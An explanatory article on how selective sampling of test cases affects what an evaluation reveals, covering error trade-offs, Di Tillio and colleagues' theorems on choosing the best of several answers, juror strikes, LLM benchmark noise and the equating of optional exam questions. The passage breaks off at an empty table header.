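# Selective sampling before evaluation: how the choice of cases changes what a test reveals

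## What a test reveals and who chooses the cases

Selective sampling before evaluation means choosing, by some rule other than chance, which cases a test scores or which scores the person judging them sees. It occurs in school examinations, clinical trials, audits and the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whether the person choosing wants a particular outcome or only wants to save time and money, the result reflects the choice as well as the thing being tested.

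The *evaluator* is whoever reads the result and decides what to do about it, such as an examiner, a regulator, an auditor, or someone comparing AI models in a table. The *candidate* is the person, treatment or model under test. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) showed mathematically that an evaluator can sometimes learn more from hand-picked cases than from the same number of random ones, provided the evaluator understands how somebody picked them.

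### A noisy score and a cutoff

In many tests, a measurement produces a score, and the evaluator accepts the candidate if the score reaches a fixed value, the *cutoff*. Mistakes happen because the score depends partly on luck. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their simplified picture, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will treat some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones.

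Accepting a candidate that the evaluator should reject is a *false positive*. Rejecting one that the evaluator should accept is a *false negative*. (In the glaucoma case, "accepting" means making the diagnosis.)

A numerical example shows exactly how the two errors are related. Suppose a weak candidate scores 0 on average and a strong candidate scores 2. Noise makes each score vary around its average in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. According to *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, normal distributions with equal spread are the most common model in research on such decisions. The paper applies the model to family doctors deciding whether to refer patients for suspected cancer.

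Now set the cutoff at 1.645. A weak candidate passes only with a lucky error of at least 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. A strong candidate fails if the error is below −0.355, which happens about 36% of the time. Other cutoffs give other pairs of errors:

| Cutoff | Weak candidates accepted (false positives) | Strong candidates rejected (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.645 | 26% | 9% |
| 1.000 | 16% | 16% |
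| 1.645 | 5% | 36% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 63% |

Plotting these pairs for every possible cutoff gives the test's trade-off curve. Moving the cutoff shifts the evaluator to another point on the curve, where one error is lower and the other is higher. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast-cancer screening. A radiologist who calls for further examination when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and falsely flag 20 of 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% would catch 95 of the cancers but falsely flag 50 of the healthy women.

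Both rates are shares of a known type of candidate. A false-positive rate of 5% means that 5% of weak candidates get through, not that 5% of accepted candidates are weak. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are weak, a cutoff of 1.645 lets through 45 of them and about 64 of the 100 strong ones, so around two in five accepted candidates are weak.

The right cutoff depends on how common weak candidates are and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example, a strong candidate is e^(2x−2) times as likely as a weak one to score exactly x. That ratio is 1 at a score of 1 and about 3.6 at 1.645. So if weak and strong candidates are equally common, an evaluator should choose a cutoff of 1.645 only if they consider a false positive about 3.6 times as bad as a false negative.

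### How well a test separates weak from strong

The evaluator can reduce both errors at once only with a better test. A test is more *informative* if it produces fewer false negatives at the same false-positive rate, once the evaluator has set the cutoff well. Economists call this "accuracy". AI researchers use "accuracy" for a model's score, the share of questions it answers correctly, and a model can score 90% on a test that barely distinguishes good models from bad ones.

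For equal bell curves a short formula gives the whole trade-off:

false-negative rate = Φ(z − d)

Here Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below y. The number z sets the false-positive rate (1.645 for 5%), and d is the gap between the strong and weak averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so the averages matter only through their gap. In the running example d is 2, so the evaluator rejects Φ(−0.355), or 36%, of the strong candidates. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, the evaluator could still hold false positives to 5% but would reject 62% of the strong candidates. With a standard deviation of 0.75, the evaluator would reject 15%.

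With only two types of candidate, tests can be compared by their two error rates alone, a result that appears in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953). Even so, the error-rate curves of two tests can cross, so that one test is better for a cautious evaluator and the other for a lenient one. The comparison is harder still with many grades of candidate. In *Comparing Location Experiments*, Lehmann (1988) argued that requiring one test to beat another for every conceivable decision is too strict, and proposed comparing tests only on decisions where a better candidate calls for a higher action, such as a higher grade or a larger dose. Di Tillio and his co-authors build on this definition.

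### Random samples and selected samples

A score usually summarises many cases, and somebody has to decide which cases to include. The *pool* is the set of all cases that someone could have scored or shown, such as every question on a syllabus, every eligible patient, or every run of an experiment. In a *random sample*, chance alone determines which cases the evaluator sees. A *selected sample* is one chosen in any other way.

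Random samples can mislead too, but by an amount that the evaluator can calculate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two language models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each question drawn has an even chance of being one that A can answer, A's total has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 questions, so B's 2-question lead could easily be due to chance in which questions were drawn. Wang distinguishes this sampling noise from the noise that arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Asking each question many times averages out the second kind of noise but doesn't reduce sampling noise, which only more questions can do. With 400 questions, the standard deviation of A's score would fall from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

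Whether chance in the selection of questions matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In AI research, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions used to compare models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST (2026) distinguishes a model's performance on those questions from its performance across the wider universe of similar ones. Most people who consult a benchmark care about the wider universe. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without clear evidence that they differ on the universe, because an estimate for the universe has to account for chance in which questions the builder drew.

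The usual margin of error assumes that cases are drawn at random, so it doesn't account for deliberate selection. If a candidate can answer 100 of the 200 questions in a pool, an examiner who draws 100 at random will see about 50 right answers, give or take a few. Someone who knows which questions the candidate can answer could submit exactly those and report a score of 100%. Doubling both the pool and the sample would leave the score at 100%. The usual formula would give a perfect score a margin of error of zero.

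Several people may choose the cases. A candidate may pick which questions to answer. A researcher may decide which subjects enter a study or which results to publish. The builder of a benchmark decides which questions to keep, and a checker who cannot afford to check every case establishes the true answer for only some of them. In an audit, the audited party may supply the records. Candidates, researchers and audited parties usually have a stake in the outcome, but benchmark builders and checkers can also distort a result through their choices, even though they often have no stake in it.

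### Shifted scores and lost information

The choice of cases can raise or lower scores, and it can change how well the scores separate weak candidates from strong ones. The evaluator can correct for a shift in scores but not for a loss of separation.

Suppose the choice of cases adds exactly 1 to every candidate's score. Weak candidates now average 1 and strong ones 3, with the same noise as before. An evaluator who knows this can raise the cutoff from 1.645 to 2.645 and restore the old error rates of 5% and 36%. In the formula, d is still 2, but a given score now means something different. A score of 1.645 used to be 3.6 times as likely from a strong candidate as from a weak one, and it is now about twice as likely from a weak one. In the 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine. If the healthiest patients take a new treatment,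 good outcomes become more common, but each good outcome is weaker evidence that the treatment works.

In practice, selection rarely shifts scores without also changing their distribution in other ways. Di Tillio and colleagues identify one special case in which it does. When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, reporting the highest of k results adds the logarithm of k to the score without changing its spread.

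Deleting low scores can make a test less informative. In a variant of the running example, someone has a large pool of results for one candidate, each with the same bell-curve noise. They delete every result below 1 and pass on one of the rest at random. The average for weak candidates rises from 0 to about 1.53, because most of their results were below 1 and only the lucky ones remain. The average for strong candidates rises only from 2 to about 2.29. An evaluator who knows the rule and wants to keep false positives at 5% has to raise the cutoff to about 2.41, and will then reject 60% of strong candidates instead of 36%. Other cutoffs also give a worse tradeoff between false positives and rejected strong candidates than before the deletion. Di Tillio and colleagues prove more generally that, with normal noise, cutting off more of either tail always makes a single observation less informative.

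The loss depends on the particular selection rule, and other rules can produce a gain. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, compares three things a biased researcher might do in a clinical trial: recruit the subjects who stand to benefit most, assign the treatment according to how subjects would have fared without it, or report only some of the outcomes. In a simple model where accepting the treatment is costly enough, the evaluator loses from selective recruitment and selective reporting but gains from selective assignment. The model allows only two-valued outcomes, so it proves that a gain is possible but not how common gains are.

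Benchmark builders can also choose questions that make a test more informative. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how widely a benchmark spreads the scores of different language models and how much one model's score varies near the end of its training. The ratio of spread to variation helped predict whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither quantity alone was much use. They then found subsets of existing benchmarks that had a higher ratio than the full sets and gave better predictions, in some cases with fewer than half the questions. However, their measure of noise covers variation during training, not the luck of which questions the builder drew, which has a larger effect on a shorter benchmark.

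Comparing two candidates offers some protection against a shift in scores, because a shift that affects both equally does not change the difference between them. That protection fails when the choice of cases affects the two unequally. Swets, Getty and colleagues (1991) pointed out that in medical diagnosis, the difficulty of the cases can affect the measured performance of one method more than another's, so a comparison of two imaging techniques, for example, may partly reflect which patients the investigators included.

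### Known and hidden selection

All the corrections so far assume *known selection*, in which the evaluator knows the selection rule and the size of the pool. Selection is *hidden* when the evaluator does not know that it took place or how far it went.

In the earlier example, the choice of cases adds 1 to every score. An evaluator unaware of this leaves the cutoff at 1.645, which has the same effect as lowering it to 0.645 on the original test. False positives rise from 5% to 26%, and false negatives fall from 36% to 9%. Out of 100 weak and 100 strong candidates, the evaluator wrongly accepts 21 more and wrongly rejects 27 fewer. For someone who regards a false positive as 3.6 times as bad as a false negative, the added false positives do far more harm than the avoided false negatives would have done. The scores still contain the information needed to avoid this loss, and the evaluator would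 only have to learn of the shift to use it.

An evaluator who suspects selection but doesn't know its extent can lose information, even if the same selection would be harmless when known. Suppose scores are equally likely to have risen by 1 or not to have moved. To hold false positives to 5% on average, the evaluator must set the cutoff at about 2.34, which rejects 44% of strong candidates. An evaluator who knew whether scores had risen would reject 36% in either case. The uncertainty does harm because a middling score might come from a strong candidate or from a weak one with a boost. Di Tillio and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Gumbel noise, where known selection doesn't hurt the evaluator but any doubt about its extent does, though a little doubt does only a little harm.

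Evaluators who are told that selection may have occurred may still fail to allow for it properly. Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested this in a laboratory experiment, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*. Some participants played researchers who could manipulate a sample to win approval, and others played evaluators who granted or refused it. The researchers behaved much as theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, the power to manipulate should sometimes hurt researchers, because a wary evaluator is harder to convince, but in the experiment researchers always gained from it. This would happen if evaluators discounted the evidence too little, although other mistakes on their part could produce the same pattern.

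## A candidate who answers the best questions from a larger set

An exam that offers a choice of questions is a simple case of known selection, because the examiner wrote the list and knows how many questions each candidate could choose from. In the *agrégation*, the competitive exam that recruits teachers for French high schools and universities, each candidate draws two subjects at random and speaks on whichever suits them better, without having to justify the choice. Di Tillio and colleagues (2021) use this procedure as an example in studying whether an examiner learns more from the chosen subject than from one assigned at random.

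The mathematics agrégation also works much like a test with a cutoff. Picaronny (2024), the president of its jury, reports in *Rapport de jury* that the jury admitted 315 people that year, although it had 365 posts to fill. The last person admitted averaged 8.1 out of 20, and the jury has kept the bar there since 2015. The average covers written papers as well as orals, so the chosen subject decides only part of the result.

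### The examiner's and the candidate's best moves

In the model, the candidate sees k questions and must answer exactly n of them, and the examiner knows both numbers. The score on each question is the candidate's ability plus noise. The noise covers everything specific to that question, including whether the candidate happens to know the topic well. It is drawn independently for each question from the same distribution. Before choosing, the candidate knows what they would score on every question.

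A higher score is at least as strong evidence of ability as a lower one, so the examiner does best by accepting candidates above some cutoff. A candidate who faces a cutoff does best by submitting the n highest of their k scores. Neither has a reason to change, so the examiner can assume that the submitted scores are the candidate's best n.

Take the simplest case, where the candidate answers one question. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise on a single question is at most x. The highest of k noise values is at most x only if all k of them are. Because they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

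probability that the highest of k is at most x = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)^k

In the running example, where weak candidates average 0 and strong ones 2, a weak candidate scores below the cutoff of 1.645 on 95% of questions. The chance of scoring below it on all five questions in a set is 0.95^5, or 77%. So if candidates could choose their best of five questions and the examiner kept the same cutoff, 23% of weak candidates would pass instead of 5%.

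### Holding false positives fixed

The examiner will therefore raise the cutoff, which by itself makes it harder for strong candidates to pass too. To see whether the test has improved, Di Tillio and colleagues follow Lehmann in choosing the new cutoff so that false positives stay the same, and then comparing false negatives. With five questions and normal noise, the calculation has three steps.

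1. To keep false positives at 5%, the new cutoff y must satisfy Φ(y)^5 = 0.95. This means Φ(y) = 0.95^(1/5) = 0.9898, so y is about 2.32.
2. A strong candidate fails only if all five scores are below 2.32, which requires all five noise values to be below 0.32. The probability for each is Φ(0.32), or 0.625.
3. The false-negative rate is 0.625^5, or about 9.5%.

With one random question, the examiner rejected 36% of strong candidates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are weak. When candidates answer the best questions from a larger set, the examiner still accepts 45 of the weak ones, but accepts about 90 of the 100 strong ones instead of 64. The share of weak candidates among those accepted falls from around two in five to one in three.

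The examiner could also use the improvement to reduce both errors. A cutoff of 2.90 would bring false negatives back to 36%, and any cutoff between 2.32 and 2.90 gives fewer errors of both kinds than the random question did. At 2.6, for example, false positives are 2.3% and false negatives 20%. Under an equivalent form of Lehmann's definition, a test is more informative if the cutoff that gives the old false negative rate is higher than the cutoff that gives the old false positive rate.

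Exponential noise reverses the result, even though its standard deviation is also 1 and the gap between weak and strong candidates is still 2. This noise is never negative, and it exceeds x with probability e^(−x), so small values are the most common.

1. With one random question, false positives are 5% when e^(−x) = 0.05, which puts the cutoff at 3.00. A strong candidate fails if the noise is below 1.00, and the probability of that is 1 − e² × 0.05, or 63%.
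2. With the best of five, the probability that a single noise value exceeds the cutoff must be 1 − 0.9898, or 0.0102. The cutoff rises to 4.58.
3. A strong candidate exceeds that cutoff on a given question with probability e² × 0.0102, or 0.075. The probability of failing on all five is 0.925^5, or about 68%.

Here the choice of questions has made the test worse, even though the examiner knows about it and has adjusted the cutoff correctly.

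### The shape of the noise

Each of these calculations compares the tests at only one false-positive rate and one gap in ability. Theorem 1 of the paper covers all rates and gaps when the candidate answers one question. Its condition concerns the function −log F(ε), which is large when the noise ε is low and falls towards zero as ε rises.

- If −log F is *logconcave*, meaning that log(−log F) is a concave function of ε, a larger k always makes the test more informative. In words, −log F falls by a growing percentage with each further unit of noise. Normal noise has this property. So does logistic noise, which follows a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails.
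- If −log F is *logconvex*, meaning that log(−log F) is convex, a larger k always makes the test less informative. In this case the percentage fall shrinks. Exponential noise is the main example.

The first condition is as weak as it can be. If −log F is not logconcave, there is at least one decision for which enlarging the pool does not always help. (The proof of this part lets k take fractional values.)

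The percentiles of the best score show why the condition works. The highest of k noise values is below ε with probability p when F(ε)^k = p, which is the same as −log F(ε) = (−log p)/k. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, −log F therefore falls by a factor of log 0.05 / log 0.95, or about 58, whatever k is. Raising k only moves both percentiles to the right. If −log F falls proportionally faster there, the percentiles end up closer together. With normal noise, the distance between them shrinks from 3.3 for one random question to 2.2 for the best of five, but with exponential noise it grows from 2.9 to 3.8. Lehmann had shown that when noise simply adds to ability, a test is more informative exactly when every pair of percentiles is closer together.

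The Gumbel distribution lies on the boundary between the two cases. Its formula is F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)). (The paper's introduction leaves out the second minus sign, but the later analysis has it right.) Then −log F is exp(−ε), which falls by the same percentage everywhere, and

F(ε)^k = exp(−k·exp(−ε)) = exp(−exp(−(ε − log k)))

This is the shift by log k mentioned earlier. With five questions, the examiner raises the cutoff by log 5, about 1.61, and both error rates are the same as before.

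The intuition is that when candidates choose, their scores come from the lucky end of the noise distribution, so it matters how quickly extreme luck becomes rare. Among normal noise values above 2, only about 6% exceed 3, and among those above 3, only about 2% exceed 4. Five attempts therefore give a weak candidate some luck but hardly ever enough to look strong, and the best scores of equally able candidates are close together.

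The lower tail matters as well. In the 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues explain that choice can hurt if the upper tail is thicker than a Gumbel's or the lower tail is thinner. Exponential noise has a thinner lower tail because it is never negative. A strong candidate therefore can't score below 2, so any score below 2 proves that a candidate is weak. On a random question, 86% of weak candidates score below 2, compared with only 48% when they can choose from five questions.

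The examiner also learns something about the other scores from the best of k. If the best of five is a mediocre 1, the four unseen scores were no higher. Deleting every score below a fixed value, as in the earlier example, gives no such information, and with normal noise it makes the test worse. Di Tillio and colleagues note that the examiner still benefits from the candidate's choice when slightly unsure of k, although greater uncertainty tends to do harm.

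### Very large pools

If choosing from five questions helps, choosing from 500 might reveal a candidate's ability completely. Theorem 3 gives the condition for this in terms of the *hazard rate*, f(ε)/(1 − F(ε)), where f is the density of the noise. The hazard rate measures how quickly the probability remaining beyond ε runs out. If it grows without limit, the examiner's information becomes perfect as k grows, even from one answer. If it levels off, the information approaches that of a single draw with Gumbel noise whose scale is 1 divided by the limiting hazard rate.

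The normal distribution's hazard rate grows without limit. For exponential noise it is always 1, and for standard logistic noise it approaches 1. The table gives the false-negative rates in the running example, with the false-positive rate held at 5%.

| Noise | One random question | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Limit as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1% | 23.2% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
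| Logistic | 72.0% | 70.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Gumbel | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Exponential | 63.1% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

The logistic and exponential rows approach the Gumbel figure from opposite sides. Choice makes little difference in either row, and the large gains appear only in the normal row. The rows' starting values are not comparable with each other, because standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8. With the agrégation's pool of two subjects, normal noise would imply a fall from 36% to 23%.

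The limit depends on parts of the distribution that an examiner would almost never observe. Di Tillio and colleagues consider noise with a density proportional to exp(−|ε|^γ). Every value of γ above 1 leads to perfect information in the limit, but γ = 1 does not. An examiner could not distinguish γ = 1 from γ = 1.01 with any realistic number of exam marks. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what an actual exam with a huge question list would achieve, and the middle columns of the table are more relevant.

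The same mathematics applies when competition selects the cases. In an auction, an outsider who sees only the winning bids sees the highest few of k bids. Economists already knew when the winning bids reveal everything as the number of bidders grows without limit. The new finding was that adding a bidder can make the winning bids less informative, as happens when bidders' private estimates have exponential noise.

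### Several answers

Many exams ask for more than one answer. First-year microeconomics students at Bocconi University in Milan answer four questions out of five or two out of three. This is harder to analyze because choosing the best answers makes their scores depend on one another. For example, if the best answer scored 1.2, the second-best cannot have scored 1.5.

Theorem 2 deals with this by adding the answers one at a time. Once the examiner has seen the best score, the second-best is the highest of the k − 1 remaining scores, all of which lie below the first. The proof uses the *reverse hazard rate*, f/F. Taking the highest of m draws multiplies this ratio by m, and ruling out everything above a known score leaves it unchanged. The proof compares strong and weak candidates by dividing the ratio for one by the ratio for the other, so m cancels and the same condition covers every answer.

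For noise that adds to ability, a larger k makes the test more informative if f/F is logconcave, and less informative if f/F is logconvex and the noise has no upper limit. This is slightly stricter than the condition for one answer, but a larger k still makes the test more informative with normal or logistic noise and less informative with exponential noise. The theorem also covers cases where ability does more than shift the score. A gain then requires that f/F for the more able candidate, divided by f/F for the less able one, rises with the score.

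Di Tillio and colleagues apply the result to a clinical trial run by a biased researcher who knows how each of k patients would fare without the new treatment. The researcher gives the treatment to the n healthiest and uses the n sickest as controls. If the noise is normally distributed, an evaluator who knows how the patients were assigned learns more than from a randomised trial. The treated group is more informative for the same reason as a candidate's best answers. The controls help too, because their results indicate how healthy the treated patients were to begin with. Real trials seldom meet either of the argument's assumptions: that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and that the evaluator knows how untreated outcomes vary in the population.

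### Choosing the worst answer

If the examiner, or someone hostile to the candidate, picks the question the candidate answers worst, the test also becomes more informative when the noise is normally distributed. In the running example, using the worst of five answers gives a false negative rate of about 8%, slightly lower than using the best of five. The examiner has to lower the cutoff to about −0.12, and a strong candidate then fails only if at least one of the five answers is exceptionally unlucky.

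With exponential noise, picking the worst answer works well. The lowest of five noise values is usually close to zero, so the examiner can keep false positives at 5% with a cutoff of 0.60. Strong candidates never score below 2, so all of them pass.

Picking the better of two answers and picking the worse can't both be less informative than picking one at random. If an examiner draws two answers at random and a coin toss decides whether to read the better or the worse one, an examiner who doesn't know how the coin landed is reading a random answer. Knowing the result can't make the examiner worse off, so the better and worse answers must be, on average, at least as informative as a random one.

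When noise is symmetric, the best and the worst are mirror images, so if choosing one were harmful for every decision, choosing the other would be too. Symmetric noise therefore never makes choice harmful for every decision. In all the paper's examples where choice is harmful, the noise is asymmetric.

### Setting more questions to save marking

Choice can also save the examiner work. With normal noise and false positives at 5%, averaging the marks on two random answers gives false negatives of about 12%, while marking only the candidate's best of five gives 9.5%. Marking only the best of ten gives 3.5%, about the same as the 3.4% from averaging three random answers. Averaging the marks on all five answers would give 0.2%, so the case for choice depends on marking taking a lot of work compared with writing questions.

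More generally, Proposition 2 shows that if the hazard rate of the noise grows without limit and writing questions takes little enough effort, the examiner sets more questions than they mark in every optimal exam. The proof starts from the best exam without choice, which must use a limited number of questions because marking takes effort. By Theorem 3, a single answer chosen from a large enough pool gives close to perfect information, so it beats that exam even though the examiner marks only one answer. In the extreme case where candidates can only fall short of their ability and their shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, the examiner should never mark more than one answer, because the best one already contains all the information the others could add.

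Sometimes the candidate decides how large the pool is. An applicant who has to submit one piece of past work can produce three pieces or thirty before choosing, and the evaluator doesn't see how many. In Proposition 3, the evaluator still infers the number from how much effort it takes the applicant to produce another piece. If each piece takes little effort and the hazard rate again grows without limit, the evaluator prefers one chosen piece to any number of random ones, because the applicant does most of the work of producing the information.

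Applicants may gain nothing from the extra work. With Gumbel noise, the evaluator discounts the chosen piece by exactly as much as the larger pool improved it, so both sides make the same decisions as before. Di Tillio and colleagues call this wasted effort "a pure rat race". When choice does make the test more informative, it helps applicants if the evaluator was inclined to reject them without evidence and harms them if the evaluator was inclined to accept.

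If applicants can submit as much as they like, they submit everything, because the evaluator assumes that anything held back was bad. The evaluator then has to read the whole pile, and the applicant decides how big it is. Proposition 4 shows that an evaluator can do better by committing in advance to read only one piece, again when pieces are easy to produce and the hazard rate grows without limit. This limit gives the applicant a reason to build a large pool without giving the evaluator more to read.

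### Jurors removed by both sides

In some trials, each side's lawyers may strike a certain number of potential jurors, a right known as *peremptory challenge*. Di Tillio and colleagues model a judge who sets a sentence after hearing the opinion of one juror. From an odd number k of potential jurors, each side removes (k − 1)/2. The prosecution strikes those who think the defendant least guilty and the defence strikes those who think the defendant most guilty, which leaves the juror with the median opinion.

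By Theorem 5, the median juror is more informative than a random one if the noise in jurors' opinions satisfies the conditions under which picking the highest and picking the lowest both help, as normal noise does. If opinions follow the running example and the judge keeps the rate of false positives (sentences that are too harsh) at 5%, the false negative rate is 1.8% with the median of five jurors and 36% with a random juror. The median also does far better than the highest or lowest of the five opinions, because it discards unusual errors in both directions. Even without any condition on the tails of the noise, a random juror can't be more informative than the median one for every decision.

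The model treats jurors' opinions as evidence of guilt, whereas earlier economic models of jury challenges treated them as unrelated to guilt. But it leaves out deliberation and verdicts by several jurors. In the model, both sides also have the same number of strikes and are equally good at reading jurors. If only one side could read them, the opinion left after the strikes would no longer be the median.

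### How well real exams fit the model

The large gains from choice depend on candidates knowing which question they will answer best. Section 6.3 of the paper relaxes this assumption by having candidates choose based on a forecast of each score. For a single answer, the effect keeps the same direction as long as the unforeseen part of the score has a logconcave density, as normal noise does, but it can be much smaller. In the running example with five questions, false negatives are 9.5% when candidates know their best question. They rise to about 21% if the noise in the forecasts has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the scores, and to about 31% if the correlation is 0.5, compared with 36% for a random question.

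The paper has a weaker result for a candidate who answers several questions. It assumes that the unforeseen part of the score is the same for every question, as when a marker is unexpectedly strict with the whole script. It therefore doesn't cover a candidate who misjudges one question but not another, which is probably the more common mistake.

The benefit of choice also depends on how independent the questions are. A candidate who is ill on the day will do worse on every question, and choosing among them won't help the examiner see past the illness. If half of the variance in the noise is common to all five questions, choice still helps, but the best of five has a false negative rate of about 25%, rather than the 9.5% expected with independent noise.

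The model also counts knowledge of a particular topic as noise. This suits an examiner who wants to measure general ability, but not one who wants teachers to know the whole syllabus, because a candidate who avoids a topic hides the gap that examiner is looking for.

The analysis also assumes that a given amount of noise adds equally to every candidate's score, whatever their ability. In comments on an early version of the paper, Kirkegaard (2017), in *Discussion of "Strategic Sample Selection"*, pointed out that the results depend heavily on this and on the noise having no fixed limits. Suppose noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and strong candidates are better by 0.5. An examiner who refuses to reject any strong candidate must set the cutoff at 0.5, which accepts 50% of weak candidates on a random question but 97% on the best of five, so this examiner should forbid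 choice. An examiner who refuses to accept any weak candidate must set the cutoff at 1, which rejects 50% of strong candidates on a random question but only 3% on the best of five, so this examiner should allow choice. Kirkegaard notes that if the same noise multiplies ability instead of adding to it, the best-of-k test is better for every examiner.

Exam marks are limited in a different way, because everyone faces the same maximum. The extreme case is a question marked only right or wrong. Suppose weak candidates can answer half of all questions and strong candidates 90%. If the examiner asks one random question and accepts everyone who answers it correctly, the false positive rate is 50% and the false negative rate is 10%. If candidates instead choose which of five questions to answer, 97% of weak candidates and practically all strong ones answer correctly. To bring false positives back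 to 50%, the examiner would have to randomly reject about half of the candidates who answer correctly, which would raise the false negative rate to 48%. The theorems exclude this case because they require noise with a smooth, logconcave density, and they fit best when most marks are well below the maximum.

Two more conditions are hard to check in practice. The model assumes that all questions are equally difficult, but Di Tillio and colleagues acknowledge that examiners find such questions hard to write. Published marks also don't show which noise distribution applies. In Picaronny's report, marks in the algebra oral have a standard deviation of 4.6 points out of 20 among candidates who sat every paper, but that figure reflects both differences in ability and luck. Without repeated marks for the same candidates, we can't tell whether the agrégation is closer to the normal row of the table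 or the exponential one.

The agrégation's rules also limit the candidate's choice. After presenting a lesson plan, the candidate must offer at least two "developments", results that they can prove in detail without notes, and the jury decides which one they will present. Candidates who offer only one, or several of very uneven difficulty, lose marks, so it is risky to rely on a single well-rehearsed proof. Even so, Picaronny complains that too many candidates force favourite proofs into lessons where they don't belong, which the jury penalises severely. Candidates therefore make part of the selection during months of preparation, from a pool of rehearsed material that differs between candidates and that the jury can't count.

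## Real exams that let candidates choose questions

Oxford's examiners offered schoolboys a choice of questions as early as 1858. Patterson (2013) recounts in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* that the examiners set far more questions than they expected anyone to answer, partly to leave "the least occasion for subsequent complaint". Testing researchers have criticized the practice ever since, mainly because candidates who answer different questions have taken different tests, which may not be equally hard.

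Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, concluded that examiners can't fairly allow choice unless they can correct for such differences. Much of the research behind this view used chemistry exams from the Advanced Placement (AP) programme, in which American high school students take college-level courses. In one version, candidates had to answer three of five long problems, which allowed ten possible combinations. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, treated each combination as a separate form of the test, put together by the candidate.

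Letting candidates choose questions can produce an unmanageable number of exam forms. In Slovenia's Matura, the national exam at the end of secondary school, biology candidates answer five of nine optional questions, which allows 126 combinations. *Allowing Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* (Cankar, 2010) reports that the 1,206 candidates of spring 2008 used 123 of them, an average of about ten candidates per combination. In sociology, two candidates can sit the same exam without answering any of the same questions.

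### Why equating needs the missing answers

*Equating* means converting marks on different forms to a common scale, so that equally good performances get the same result. If comparable groups take forms A and B, each mark on A converts to the mark at the same percentile on B. If the groups differ, examiners can link the forms through a compulsory section. To convert a mark on A, they find the compulsory mark at the same percentile among A's candidates. They then find that compulsory mark's percentile among B's candidates and take the mark on B at that percentile.

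This can go wrong when candidates have chosen which questions to answer. Suppose half the candidates answer question A and half question B, and the two groups do equally well on the compulsory section. Those who chose A average 12 marks on it, and those who chose B average 9. An examiner might conclude that B is 3 marks harder and add 3 marks to every answer to B. That would be right if both groups would have averaged 12 on A and 9 on B. But perhaps those who chose B had never studied A's topic and would have averaged only 6 on A, while those who chose A would have averaged 9 on B. Then both questions would average 9 across all candidates, and the extra 3 marks would be unjustified. The examiner sees the same marks in both cases.

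The adjustment therefore assumes that candidates with the same compulsory mark would do equally well on an optional question whether or not they chose it. Statisticians call such unwritten answers *missing at random*. Ordinary exam data can't confirm this assumption, because candidates didn't write the answers needed to check it. But the data can sometimes rule out equal difficulty. *The Optional Essay Problem and the Hypothesis of Equal Difficulty AP* (Allen, Holland and Thayer, 1993) derives conditions that must hold if the optional essays in an exam with a compulsory part are equally hard. Meeting these conditions wouldn't prove that the essays are equally hard.

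Simulations give some idea of how wrong the estimates can be when the assumption fails. In one by Bradlow and Thomas, which Patterson describes, 95% of above-average candidates picked the easier of two questions and 95% of below-average candidates picked the harder. Standard methods then made hard questions look even harder and easy ones even easier. Patterson thought it unrealistic that weak candidates would seek out hard questions, and instead simulated weak candidates who couldn't tell which question was easier. The estimates of the questions' difficulty and of the markers' behaviour were still seriously wrong.

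### How much optional questions differ

Cankar estimated the differences in the Matura's physics papers for 2008 and 2009, each taken by about 1,500 candidates. They answered 40 compulsory multiple-choice questions, worth one point each, and four of five longer problems, worth ten points each. Cankar used the Rasch model, which places ability and difficulty on the same scale. For a question marked right or wrong,

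probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, but only 27% of the time if the question is one unit harder. The difficulty of the five optional problems ranged from 0.29 to 1.24 in 2008 and from −0.33 to 0.95 in 2009. For some candidates in 2008, choosing one problem over another made a difference of about 4 points out of 80, or nearly a third of a grade.

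These estimates assume that the answers are missing at random. Cankar defends this assumption by arguing that choice is not straightforwardly associated with ability. But it can still fail, because two candidates of equal ability may each pick the topic they know better. A problem that attracts the candidates who know its topic will look easier than it is.

*An investigation of the comparability of scores between optional questions* (He and Black, 2020), a larger study for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, covers seven courses in three subjects. GCSEs are exams that pupils take at about 16, with grades from 9 down to 1, and A levels come about two years later. For one analysis, He and Black sorted candidates into ten bands by their results elsewhere and compared average marks on each option within each band. The table shows the largest differences they found.

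| Subject | Gap between easiest and hardest option, 2018 (share of maximum mark) | Same gap, 2019 | Gap in the overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
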